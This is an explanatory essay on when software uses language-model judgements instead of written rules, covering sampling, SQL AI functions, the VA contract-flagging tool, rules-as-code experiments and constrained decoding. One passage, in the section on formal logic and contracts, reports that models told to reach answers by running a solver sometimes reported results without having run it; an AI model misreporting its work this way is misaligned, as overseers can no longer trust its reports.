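# Language model judgements in place of explicit computation: testing, limiting, auditing and answering for them

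## What is a language model doing when it judges instead of computes?

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates which text is likely to follow. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and it can then answer questions, summarise, translate and sort. Companies, public bodies and researchers now build this sorting into other software. The software gives the model a document and a question about it, gets back a short answer such as "yes", and acts on that answer, often before anyone has read the document.

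Most software uses explicit computation, which means it follows rules that somebody wrote down. A program adds up payments to find out whether a customer has paid in full, and compares the date of receipt with the deadline to find out whether a form came in on time. Anyone can inspect the rules, and running the program again on the same records gives the same outcome. A semantic judgement, by contrast, is an answer that a language model gives about what a text means, or which category it belongs to, where no written rule fixes the answer.

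Suppose an agency receives 10,000 letters of complaint a month, more than its staff can read. It wants its inspectors to see the dangerous cases first, so it asks a language model about each letter, "Does this letter report a safety hazard?" Letters that get a yes go to the inspectors, and the rest wait in the ordinary queue.

A programmer could try writing a rule instead, such as one that flags every letter containing "hazard", "fire" or "shock". That rule would miss the customer who writes that the plug of her new heater turns brown and smells after an hour, and it would flag the one who was shocked by the price of a repair. Adding more words and exceptions would help up to a point. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) use the term "fuzzy functions" for tasks like this, which people find easy but crisp rules never quite capture. They took 100 such tasks, each described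 in words, had a model write an ordinary Python program for each, and tested every program on four examples. For 33 of the tasks, the program got all four wrong.

Rules do better than that on easier material. Dong and Wang (2026), in *From Interpretation to Compilation*, also had a model write one fixed program per question, and compared the program's output with the model's own answers when software queried it about every row of a table. Across 100 yes-or-no questions, the two agreed on 91% of rows. This measures only agreement with the model, because nobody had labelled the rows by hand. The gap between the two results probably comes from the material, since Zhang and colleagues set out to collect tasks that resist rules. A table of courses may already have a difficulty column, which makes "beginner-friendly" nearly a rule, whereas a letter about a heater has no such column for danger.

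Dong and Wang also print one of these programs, for "beginner-friendly courses related to machine learning". It looks for the letters "ML" anywhere in a course's title or subject, so it would accept a beginners' course in HTML. Because the rule is written down, anyone who reads the code can find that mistake without running it, fix it in one line, and know that it will stay fixed, which nobody can do with a model's wrong answer about a letter.

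### From a prompt to a yes or no

The text that goes into the model is the prompt. For the agency it consists of some instructions, the question and the letter. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text, some of them whole words and some only fragments. The model then calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

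$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can usually set. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. The software adds the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one, repeating until the model produces a token that marks the end.

Suppose that for one letter "yes" scores 2, "no" scores 1, and everything else scores so low that it can be ignored. At a temperature of 1, "yes" has a probability of 73%. A temperature of 2 lowers that to 62%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 88%. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the top-scoring token every time. An agency that ran this letter 100 times at a temperature of 1 would get "no" about 27 times, from the same model and the same words. Many current models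 also write out some working before they answer, so the final answer depends on every token drawn along the way.

All of this is arithmetic, so in that sense the model computes too. But the rules that anyone could write down here are for multiplying numbers and picking tokens, not for plugs, smells or hazards. Whatever connects a browning plug with danger is spread over the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and no one can read it off as a condition. The 73% is the probability of a word, not the chance that the letter reports a hazard. The agency would have to measure whether that figure also matches how often such answers are right.

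The surrounding program still needs a true or false, and products differ in how they get one from the model's reply. Oracle's *AI Filter Function* states that the database function returns true if the model responds with "yes" and false for any other response. Google's AlloyDB database likewise returns false when it cannot clearly detect the output, according to Google Cloud's *Perform intelligent SQL queries using AI functions*. This default is uncomfortable for the agency, because if the model replies "possibly" or declines to answer, the heater letter is grouped with the complaints about late refunds.

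BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, at least has a third value, NULL, which its AI.IF function returns when the call to the model fails, according to Google Cloud's *The AI.IF function*. But a filter in SQL, the standard language for database queries, keeps only rows whose condition is true, so it drops letters with a NULL along with the letters judged false. Under the default settings, the query stops with an error only if every call fails.

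Reading the scores directly avoids some of this. *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (Sanmartino, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's scores for the tokens "1" and "0" to accept a row, reject it or mark it as unsure.

### What the agency gives up

In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) divide the description of a task into two parts. A statement specification describes what the task should accomplish, and a solution specification describes how to check that a result accomplishes it. Their example of a task with both is "solve $x^3 - x = 0$". The equation defines what to find, and anyone can check a proposed answer by substituting it for $x$. The deadline check also has both. For some programs, engineers go further and prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

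The question "Does this letter report a safety hazard?" is loosely stated, and its answer can't be checked by substituting it back in, as the solution to an equation can. The question doesn't specify whether a near miss counts, or a fault that the shop has already repaired. A proof would need a definition that settles those points and leaves nothing to interpretation, and the model was asked because nobody could write one.

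Models do fill such gaps, sometimes well. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements for three writing tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products) and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as "if the trip goes abroad, mention visas", and the agency's open points are all conditional. Performance on unstated requirements was also less stable. When one version of a model replaced another, 5.9% of them lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the share among stated requirements. The study used writing tasks and models from 2024 and early 2025, so its percentages will not carry over to a yes-or-no judgement about letters. But models should still fall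 back on their defaults wherever a prompt leaves something unstated, and those defaults can change with a new version.

Writing a rule into the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, because the model takes in the rule as more text, which shifts the probabilities without binding them. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models by giving them small programs, along with a complete formal account of what each symbol does, and asking for the programs' final results. Accuracy reached 90% when the symbols had their usual meanings. It fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the researchers changed those meanings, for instance so that "+" subtracts and "-" adds, and also made the programs more complicated. The paper attributes this to the models often relying on what the symbols normally mean instead of the rules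 they were given. Newer models may well do better, and a legal definition of "hazard" departs far less from ordinary usage than a plus sign that subtracts. But an agency whose definition differs from the everyday one still needs the model to follow the stated meaning over the usual one.

Using a model's judgement also means that a rerun is no longer guaranteed to give the same result. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but other variation may remain. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), a test collection for database queries that call language models, notes that the functions it covers run at temperature zero and "should in principle" give the same output for the same input. It still reports running its reference queries over several rounds to check that the results were stable. A larger worry is that the model itself may change. Zhang and colleagues point out that providers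 may update a model silently. In BigQuery, if a query names no model, the system picks one that balances cost and quality. The same query could therefore send September's letters to one model and October's to another.

*Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) puts the cost of running a query over the whole of Wikipedia at a small fraction of a cent for a conventional database query, $300,000 for a commercial model service, and $320 million for human annotators. These prices are from the period of GPT-4 and are out of date, but their order matters more than the amounts. A model costs far more than a rule but far less than people, who were the alternative for questions that no rule can answer.

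### Where the judgements sit

Databases are the place where one can watch a judgement take over from a rule most directly. In BigQuery's version of SQL, the agency's question might look like this:

```
SELECT letter_id
FROM letters
WHERE received >= '2026-09-01'
  AND AI.IF(('This letter reports a safety hazard: ', body));
```

The third line is explicit computation, a comparison of two dates. The fourth might once have read `AND body LIKE '%hazard%'`, which looks for those six letters in the text. Now it sends the letter to a model with a sentence in front of it and keeps the row if the answer is true. The two conditions look alike in the query, and someone who receives the list of letters cannot tell which condition did the filtering.

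*Semantic Operators* (2024), which introduced a system called LOTUS, named this kind of instruction. A semantic operator is a database operation, such as filtering, joining, ranking or summarising, whose condition is a phrase in ordinary language that a model evaluates. A semantic filter returns every row $t$ of a table $T$ for which the model answers 1 to the phrase. The model's answers therefore define the correct result, even if they are factually wrong. *PROBE* (2026), on speeding up such queries, states that it does not assume these labels are true, and it measures quality against separate benchmark labels. Some systems offer statistical guarantees of accuracy, but accuracy here usually means closeness to the answers of a slower and better procedure, which is typically a model too.

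A semantic join applies the phrase to pairs of rows from two tables. *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently* (2025) gives the example of finding pairs of documents that contradict each other, and Google Cloud advertises matching companies to news stories that use an old or unofficial name. *Cortex AISQL* (Liskowski, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that the data company Snowflake sells, and includes a query that checks, for each sales transcript and each product, whether the customer complains about that product. The naive method calls the model once per pair, so matching the agency's 10,000 letters against a list of 500 products would take five million calls. Even so, nearly 40% of the Snowflake queries that used these functions between July and September 2025 involved more than one table.

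Language models also answer this kind of question outside databases, in tasks such as routing, labelling and grading. For routing, Zhang and colleagues build small models that pick out the lines of a computer log worth an alert, or send visitors to the right page of a website from a description of what they want. Researchers use models to label data. Kang gives the example of legal scholars who want to know how often judges rely on textualism, the doctrine that a statute means what its words say, and who would otherwise need hundreds of colleagues to read the opinions. Models also grade other models. Yang and colleagues could not check thousands of outputs by hand, so they had a model decide whether many of them met each requirement. They first checked a sample, in which the model's judgements agreed with people's 95.6% of the time on average.

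A query that asks a model to judge logs or product reviews can just as easily ask "Does this applicant have relevant experience?" or "Does this contract limit liability?" Officials have already asked a model what humanities grants are for. A wrong answer in a study of court opinions makes a trend less clear, but one about a job applicant can deny her the job, and she may never learn that a model was involved.

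The agency is somewhere in between, and its plan leaves it with four tasks. It has to test the judgement by finding out how often the model's answer matches the one trained people would give, and on which letters it does not. It has to limit the judgement to the question asked and provide for letters that do not settle that question. Once the system is running, the agency has to audit the judgements, because the letters will change and the model may too. Finally, someone has to answer for the model's "no" if the heater catches fire while the letter about it sits in the ordinary queue.

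## Which parts of a decision should be computed?

Before acting on a letter, the agency needs to know not only whether it reports a hazard, but also when it arrived, which product it concerns, whether that product is already under recall, and by what date an inspector must look at it. A language model will answer all of these questions in one reply if the prompt asks for them. But the agency already has the answers to most of the additional questions, so for those a model can at best copy the answer correctly, and it may get it wrong.

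Ordinary code should supply a field (a single item in a record) if some record already holds the one correct value, or if the value follows from a stated rule applied to values the agency has. For example, the post room's system stamps the date of arrival, and a register lists the recalled products. If the regulations give inspectors ten working days, code can work out the due date from the date of arrival and a calendar. No record or rule establishes whether the letter reports a hazard, so that field needs a semantic judgement. Identifying the product needs no judgement if the customer entered the model number on a form, but a description such as "your little white heater" has to be interpreted.

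Models copy well, but if one copied the date correctly from 99.5% of 10,000 letters a month, the agency would still record 50 wrong dates, and nothing would mark them as wrong. Faulty copying code, by contrast, tends to get every letter of the same kind wrong, so somebody is likely to notice, and one correction deals with all of them.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for veterans, used a tool that relied on a language model for nearly everything. An executive order that February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, started at the VA on 17 March and wrote the first version of the tool the next day with AI's help. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained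 the code and the contracts it flagged. The tool had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning that the VA could cancel them.

The tool first had the model extract the contract number, the total value and other details from the text, then asked it whether the contract was munchable. In both steps the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for, but experts pointed out that OpenAI's models accept inputs more than 50 times that long.

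A contract's value passes the first part of the test, because USASpending, a public database of federal spending, already held the correct figures. The model put about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the software had supplied an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page. Looking up the values would have avoided these errors, and even a line of code that counted repeated values would have exposed them.

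Deciding whether a contract supports patient care requires semantic judgement, but the prompt did not define its terms. It told the model to spare "direct patient care" without explaining what counted as "core medical/benefits" or who was a "necessary consultant". It also called for cancelling diversity programmes without describing one. The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices, on the grounds that connectivity is several steps away from treating patients. DOGE staff added clarifications after earlier mistakes, but all of them dealt with contracts that the model had failed to flag.

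Other questions in the prompt had no answer in the contract. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because VA staff could supposedly do the work themselves, but that depends on whom the VA employs and can hire, and it had a hiring freeze at the time. The prompt also asked whether prices were reasonable, which nobody can tell from the opening pages of one contract. A better model would not have helped much. The agency would have the same problem if it asked whether a letter about a heater was the third that month about the same fault, because the letter alone can't show that.

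In one case the first step returned "not found" for every field. The second step ran anyway, and the model classed the contract as meeting the criteria for cancellation, on the grounds that nothing showed it involved clinical support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. An explicit rule to stop and give the document to a person if the fields are empty would have caught this.

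Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He said that VA staff had later corrected the wrong values, and that no contract ended "without human review". "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. According to a later ProPublica report, the department also maintains that its staff reviewed everything on the list before deciding what to cut. Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025) quotes the department as saying that 585 terminations announced in March 2025 followed a "deliberative, multi-level review".

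This defence is reasonable but limited. At least two dozen of the flagged contracts ended, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research, but that doesn't show that they ended because of the model's answers. Senators asked the department's acting inspector general in a letter to look into the cancellations (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025). How well reviewers catch a model's mistakes is a separate question, but even good reviewers would have spent part of their time correcting dollar amounts that a database could have supplied.

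### Copying first, then asking

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that started with the same fault. Its engineers wanted to turn shift logs, operators' records of events at an industrial site, into summaries for the next crew and for compliance staff. Their prototype gave a model the whole log and a schema, a description of the sections the summary must contain, and asked for the finished document. Every reply was valid JSON, a standard format that other programs can read, but every reply also had at least one required section missing or empty. The next crew could have found no pending tasks in the summary even though the log listed some.

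The engineers then listed every field in the summary in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value was already in the log. This took hours, and more than half the values were there, including the time of each event, the number of each log entry, the operator's description and the severity level the operator had chosen. Other fields needed interpretation, such as what kind of event something was or whether a problem was still active. The engineers recorded the results in a field registry, a file that marks each field either as "deterministic", so that only code may fill it, or as requiring a model. The registry determined the design of a four-pass pipeline.

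The first pass uses only code, not a model. It copies the deterministic fields from the log, sorts events by time and keeps the original records for later checks. Because the fields are copies, an automatic test can confirm that each one matches its source.

In the second pass, the model answers only the questions the registry leaves to it. It receives the log's records and the timeline from the first pass. For each record, it returns the summary section where the record belongs and the values that need interpretation. Each answer includes the number of its log entry so that anyone can trace it back.

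The third pass merges the two, again without a model. For every record, code starts from the original log entry and adds only the fields the model was supposed to fill. If the operator logged a pressure alarm as "high" and the model's reply also includes a severity of "medium", the summary will have "high", because the code that fills that field never reads the model's reply. The system also logs the disagreement. With a merge like this, the figure in USASpending would have replaced the VA's $34 million every time.

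In the fourth pass, the model links each conclusion in the finished summary to the log entries it is based on and adds a confidence rating. Microsoft calls this the newest and least validated part, and nobody has yet checked the links and ratings against rigorous human review.

The engineers measured schema compliance, the share of summaries that had every required section with content in it. The prototype scored 0% and the first version of the pipeline 47%. Comparing the failures with the source logs, they found that in every failing case the operator had recorded no system conditions. The code left sections empty when this happened, so a reader couldn't tell an uneventful shift from a software fault. The engineers changed the code to add an entry stating what the system had examined and that it had found nothing. Compliance rose to 73% and then to 100%, and stayed there when they switched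 to a different model.

These figures come from 15 synthetic logs, so 47% is 7 summaries and 73% is 11. Nobody has reported how the system performs on real logs. Schema compliance also doesn't measure whether the model's judgements are right. A summary could comply fully while listing a gas leak under routine maintenance, and Microsoft gives no error rate for that kind of mistake. The rise from 47% to 100% came from better code for empty inputs, which is useful but doesn't show how well the model reads a log.

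The rule that the source always takes precedence also has a drawback. If the operator typed the wrong severity, the pipeline repeats the mistake. Similarly, a customer of the agency might choose "billing" from a menu and then describe a fire in her letter. Code should still record "billing", since the field is for her menu choice, but the agency shouldn't use that choice to decide whether her letter reports a hazard.

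### Having a model write the rule once

Values that already exist can be copied, but for values that follow from a rule, someone has to turn the rule into code. For laws, this is slow work. Governments have been trying it for years under the name "rules as code", publishing official versions of laws that computers can run. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began the practice in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be ready for digital use since the same year. The French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language built for statutes, which tend to state a general rule and then add exceptions. In Catala projects, a programmer and a legal scholar normally annotate the law together, line by line. The US tax authority's free filing system, Direct File, took more than two years and $16 million to build.

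A model can draft such code much faster. The model reads the rule once and writes a program, people check it, and it then runs as ordinary software. This is a middle course between coding every rule by hand and asking a model about every case.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) reports experiments by Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute on the rules for food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In one, researchers drew up a template of food assistance rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas and had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fill in the values. Working from its training alone, the model got none of the income and asset limits right for any state. It did much better on citizenship and work requirements, which vary little between states. When the researchers also supplied passages from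 the official manuals, nearly every value was right. One remaining error, in Georgia, occurred because the relevant passage was not among those supplied and the model gave a value anyway.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write a program to decide who in Georgia must register for work in order to get food assistance. They tried three designs:

- With the policy text and a short instruction, the program ran but was unstable and gave wrong results. At one point it used a school status that it had never asked the applicant for.
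- With the policy text and detailed instructions, the program was partly correct. It still had amounts written into the code that somebody would have to update by hand.
- In the third design, the model summarised the policy, turned the summary into an outline of the logic, and turned the outline into code. This program didn't run. The outline exempted every carer, although the policy requires the person in their care to be incapacitated or under six, and the final code inherited such mistakes.

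This was one small task, with no test cases from policy experts, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The third design is still a useful warning that dividing a task into steps helps only if somebody checks each result. Checking that the code is well formed is not enough. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. Valid code can still calculate the wrong tax, just as Microsoft's JSON was valid but left out the tasks.

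Current models do far better, at least on tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate US tax forms into a program with a separate function for each computed cell. They ran the program on tax returns people had already worked out, compared every cell, and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong result. Then they stopped changing the program and tested it on returns that certified accountants had written separately.

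When GPT-6 worked out each 2025 return directly, it got every cell right on 38% of them, or 66% if it could search the web. When it translated the forms into a program in a single pass, the program got 95% of returns right, and 100% after repair. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% right directly with web search. Its first program got 52.5%, which rose to 85% with the cell-by-cell repair and to 95% with ordinary debugging. The percentages for direct answers are consistent with a set of 50 returns and those for programs with a set of 40, so they may not be directly comparable, though the gap for GPT-6 is large.

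The finished program has more than 10,000 lines, which nobody is likely to read closely, so people check it mostly by running worked examples. The test returns for 2025 reached only 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths for different kinds of taxpayer, so a program that passed every test could still have errors in the rest. Han and colleagues therefore took 50 cells from a program by Opus 5.5 and tried to prove mathematically that each matched the reference code for every possible input. They succeeded for 43. In six of the other seven, the model's code had errors. In the seventh, the reference code wrongly gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

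People can also write the rules and have the model only read the facts. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) compared this approach with two alternatives on 100 invented cases, where the task was to work out how much tax someone owes. In the first alternative, the model worked out the amount itself. In the second, it wrote both the law and the facts as a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, afresh for each case. In the divided version, it received a hand-written Prolog translation of the law, along with five similar cases, and wrote only the facts. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run, the system gave no answer.

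They also estimated what the mistakes would cost. If $y$ is the tax owed and $\hat{y}$ the system's answer, the cost of one case in dollars is:

$$
\text{cost} =
\begin{cases}
\hat{y} - y & \text{if the answer is too high} \\
0.2\,(y - \hat{y}) & \text{if it is too low by more than } \max(5000,\ 0.1y) \\
270 & \text{if the system gives no answer} \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The second line is the US penalty for a substantial understatement of tax, and the average American spends $270 on filing a tax return. A system that never answered would therefore cost $270 a case.

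| Model | What the model did | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Worked out the tax | 48 | 52 | 0 | 533 |
| GPT-4.1 | Coded the law and the facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | 229 |
| GPT-4.1 | Coded only the facts | 87 | 8 | 5 | 248 |
| GPT-5 | Worked out the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | 299 |
| GPT-5 | Coded the law and the facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | 123 |
| GPT-5 | Coded only the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | 16 |

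GPT-5 by itself got three quarters of the cases right but cost slightly more than a system that never answered, because a few of its errors were large. The cost estimates are rough for the same reason. With GPT-4.1, the hand-coded law raised the number of right answers from 48 to 87, but the eight wrong ones were so expensive that the average cost was almost the same as when the model coded everything. The test also favours code, because the statutes had been edited to remove ambiguity.

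### What a formal rule can miss

Real laws and contracts are full of that ambiguity, which is the main objection to computing more of a decision. A more elaborate rule can miss meaning just as the keyword list for hazards did, and it may look more trustworthy.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how much meaning strict logic leaves out. They took 400 examples from a collection of confidentiality agreements in which earlier annotators had judged whether a statement follows from a clause, contradicts it or remains open. When they relabelled the examples by strict logic, 71 moved from "follows" to "open". For example, one clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that this includes things said aloud, but a logic program can't unless somebody has added the premise that speech is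 a form of disclosure. Contracts leave many such premises unwritten.

They then had five models translate clauses into formal logic and ran the results through a solver, a program that checks what follows from a set of formulas. Even when scored against the strict labels, four of the five models were less accurate this way than when asked directly. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 45.3%, below the 48% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved, from 63.1% to 74.5%. Some of the translations were incomplete or faulty. When told to reach their answer by running the solver, all five models sometimes reported results without having run it. A system that relies on a solver should therefore have ordinary software run the solver and read its output.

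The contrast with the tax forms probably comes from differences between the texts. Han and colleagues chose forms because they are the legal documents closest to software, written for ordinary taxpayers and already broken into cells. A confidentiality clause is written for a reader who can fill in what it leaves out. So the middle course suits rules that someone has already made nearly mechanical, and it works less well as more of the meaning is left unstated.

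Code can also misstate a clear rule, as happened with the $400,000 benefit. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes two human-written versions of French family benefits, one in Catala and one in OpenFisca, a widely used open-source version. The Catala version matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca. The paper finds that such checks nearly always compare one piece of code with another, or with the administration's own calculator, and hardly ever with independent records of real cases. This matters because a wrong line of code affects everyone it covers until somebody notices. A model's errors are more scattered, which spares some people but makes the errors harder to find.

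Visible and repeatable errors seem better when a rule is clear and somebody will check the code against real outcomes. Writing a rule as code can also expose faults in the rule itself. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that Prolog rules drafted with a model's help, then run separately, were better at finding inconsistencies in the US tax code.

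A language model's judgement is a better choice than explicit computation when the answer depends on what free text means, and a written rule would either need too many exceptions or miss important cases. The text must also contain enough information for a careful reader to answer the question. Many of the VA's contracts did not, once they had been cut off after 10,000 characters. Someone also has to define the terms, because an undefined term such as "direct patient care" is no easier for a model to apply than for a programmer.

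Most decisions need both computation and judgement, and a single rule can often combine them. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) does this for the Dutch law that lets a bankruptcy trustee undo deals that harmed creditors. People wrote the rule's conditions and their order in Catala, and a language model supplies only the inputs that need interpretation. The agency could write its rule the same way: a letter goes to an inspector within ten working days if it reports a safety hazard and the product is not already under recall. Code would check the recall register and count the days, and the model would answer only whether the letter reports a hazard. If the heater letter were then sent to the wrong place, staff could see whether the register, the rule or the model's answer was wrong.

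## How can a model be kept to the question it was asked?

Under the agency's rule, the only question left for the model is whether the letter reports a safety hazard. But a language model can reply with any text, including "possibly", three paragraphs of explanation or an opinion about the customer's refund. Some of the database functions described earlier handle this by counting every reply except "yes" as false. Another method is to restrict the model's output to the permitted answers.

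### Masking the other answers

Constrained decoding does this while the model is writing. Somebody first supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. A grammar can be as small as the two words "yes" and "no", or it can describe a whole JSON record with its required fields. The software then repeats these steps for each token:

1. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
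2. The software works out which tokens could come next in a valid text, given what the model has written so far.
3. It masks all the others by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises the rest, which means dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token from those that remain and adds it to the text.

If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p_i$ the model's own probability for token $i$, the new probability is:

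$$
p'_i =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j} & \text{if } i \in A \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The finished reply always fits the grammar, unless it hits a length limit and breaks off.

Suppose a customer writes only that her heater "isn't right", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.20 and "unclear" 0.50. If the grammar allows only "yes" and "no", the software removes "unclear" and divides the other two probabilities by 0.50. It reports "yes" at 0.60 and "no" at 0.40. The letter then goes to the inspectors as a "yes", and the reported result doesn't show that the model's most likely answer was "unclear".

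Suppose a model gives one letter 0.60 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no", and another 0.03 for "yes", 0.02 for "no" and 0.95 for "unclear". The first letter is a close call and the second hardly bears on the question, but after a mask that allows only "yes" and "no", both come out at 0.60 for "yes". Someone who sees only that number can't tell the two cases apart. An agency that runs its own model could log how much probability the mask removed. But if the prompt has already told the model to answer only yes or no, that instruction probably lowers the probability of "unclear" before the mask is applied, so the log may understate the doubt.

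The simplest remedy is to add "cannot tell" to the options "yes" and "no". The model can then keep its 0.50 on "cannot tell", and code can send the letter to a person.

Answers of more than one token bring another distortion, because the mask checks only the next token. Suppose the valid answers are "hazard" and "no hazard". The model starts with "hazard" 40% of the time and "no" 60% of the time, but after "no" it would usually continue with "way to tell", and with "hazard" only 10% of the time. Without the mask, it would write "hazard" in 40% of cases and "no hazard" in 6%, making "hazard" almost seven times as likely as "no hazard". The mask allows "no", because a valid answer can begin that way, and then forces "hazard" to follow, so the software reports "no hazard" 60% of the time. Using single-token answers avoids this problem, as does scoring each complete answer before comparing them.

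### Models that return only probabilities

Typed decision models need no mask because they generate no text. The caller sends a document, a question and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option. Unlike older classifiers, which learn a fixed set of labels in training, these models accept whatever options the caller lists in each request.

TypeSafe AI released the first commercial decision model, Jev, on 15 September 2026. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev can choose from a list, score a text against a scale, or estimate whether a statement is true. The company charges $0.042 per million input tokens and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. At that price, the agency could ask its question about 10,000 letters of 500 tokens each for about 21 cents. Others followed quickly. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a community index of more than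 170 decision models, and *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports a rival from Microsoft.

TypeSafe has not published how Jev works internally, but *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes methods that other models use. One inserts a marker into the input for each option and has the model calculate a score at each marker. Another reads the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to the option names. The option scores are then converted into probabilities with the same formula used for token scores, so the probabilities always add up to 1. A typed decision model therefore renormalises over the caller's list as a mask does, so this list also needs an option for doubt.

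Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers that appeared between 19 and 24 September. They found that the interface had not yet shown any accuracy advantage of its own over reading label probabilities from an ordinary model. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 didn't make that comparison at all, and none of the five that did showed an advantage. In one of the five, a dedicated decision component and the ordinary output each scored 0.761 when they started from the same underlying model and received the same training.

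Jev's gains were in speed and cost. Several claims that it matched larger models came from tests on which nearly every strong model scored close to perfect. It did worse on harder material, such as statements about confidentiality agreements, where it got 77.4% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83.2%. The review covers nine days of work on essentially one version of one product, so these figures may become outdated. The comparison with label probabilities should stay valid for longer, because it concerns the method rather than the product. An agency that already has access to an ordinary model's probabilities should try those before it buys a decision model for accuracy.

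A probability from such a model also depends on the other options listed. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, gave Jev a text with two options, the right answer and its strongest rival, and then added a third. Where the first two were in real competition, every kind of added option changed the odds between them, even one from an unrelated subject that received at most 0.1% of the probability. The typical shift was 0.20 to 0.52 in the natural logarithm of the odds, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 from repeating the request. If "yes" stood at 60% against "no", a shift of that size in its favour would raise it to between 65% and 72%. So if the agency sends every letter above 70% to an inspector and later adds "cannot tell" to the options, it has to choose the cut-off again.

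Probabilities that must add up to 1 cause trouble when two options are both right, a case that *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) examines. For example, a letter may report a smoking plug and ask for a refund. A model asked what the letter is about has to split the probability between "hazard" and "refund", and both may fall below the cut-off. Separate yes-or-no questions solve this, and in Rajput and colleagues' test they also made the scores almost independent of the other options. But when exactly one option was right, taking the one with the highest "yes" score picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. It therefore makes sense to use separate questions for facts that can be true together and keep the list for answers that exclude one another.

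### Whether models use the "cannot tell" option

Listing "cannot tell" as an answer doesn't ensure that a model will choose it when it should. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarizes earlier research on question answering, which found that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the supplied text is insufficient, although they are still often right because they answer from memory. Even accurate memory could mislead the agency. A model whose training data described a dangerous fault in a certain heater might answer "yes" for a letter that reports no such fault.

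Adding an option such as "none of the above", as TypeSafe recommends, can work much better on some tasks than on others. Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) tested this on short sums in *When the Right Answer Is Missing*. Jev picked the right total 99% of the time when it was among the three candidates, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when all three were wrong. For 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, the candidates were 642, 639 and 644, and Jev chose 639. It made no mistakes on the sums once the researchers supplied the total, and none in 64 cases about refund policy, whether or not the right answer was listed.

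The agency's question is much closer to the refund cases than to the sums, so the agency probably shouldn't expect the 7%. The experiment is still another reason to leave calculations to code. Zhong and colleagues partly fixed the problem by having the software reject the list whenever "None" passed a threshold chosen on separate problems, even if another option scored higher. Correct rejections rose to 79%, and Jev still picked the right total 97% of the time when it was on the list.

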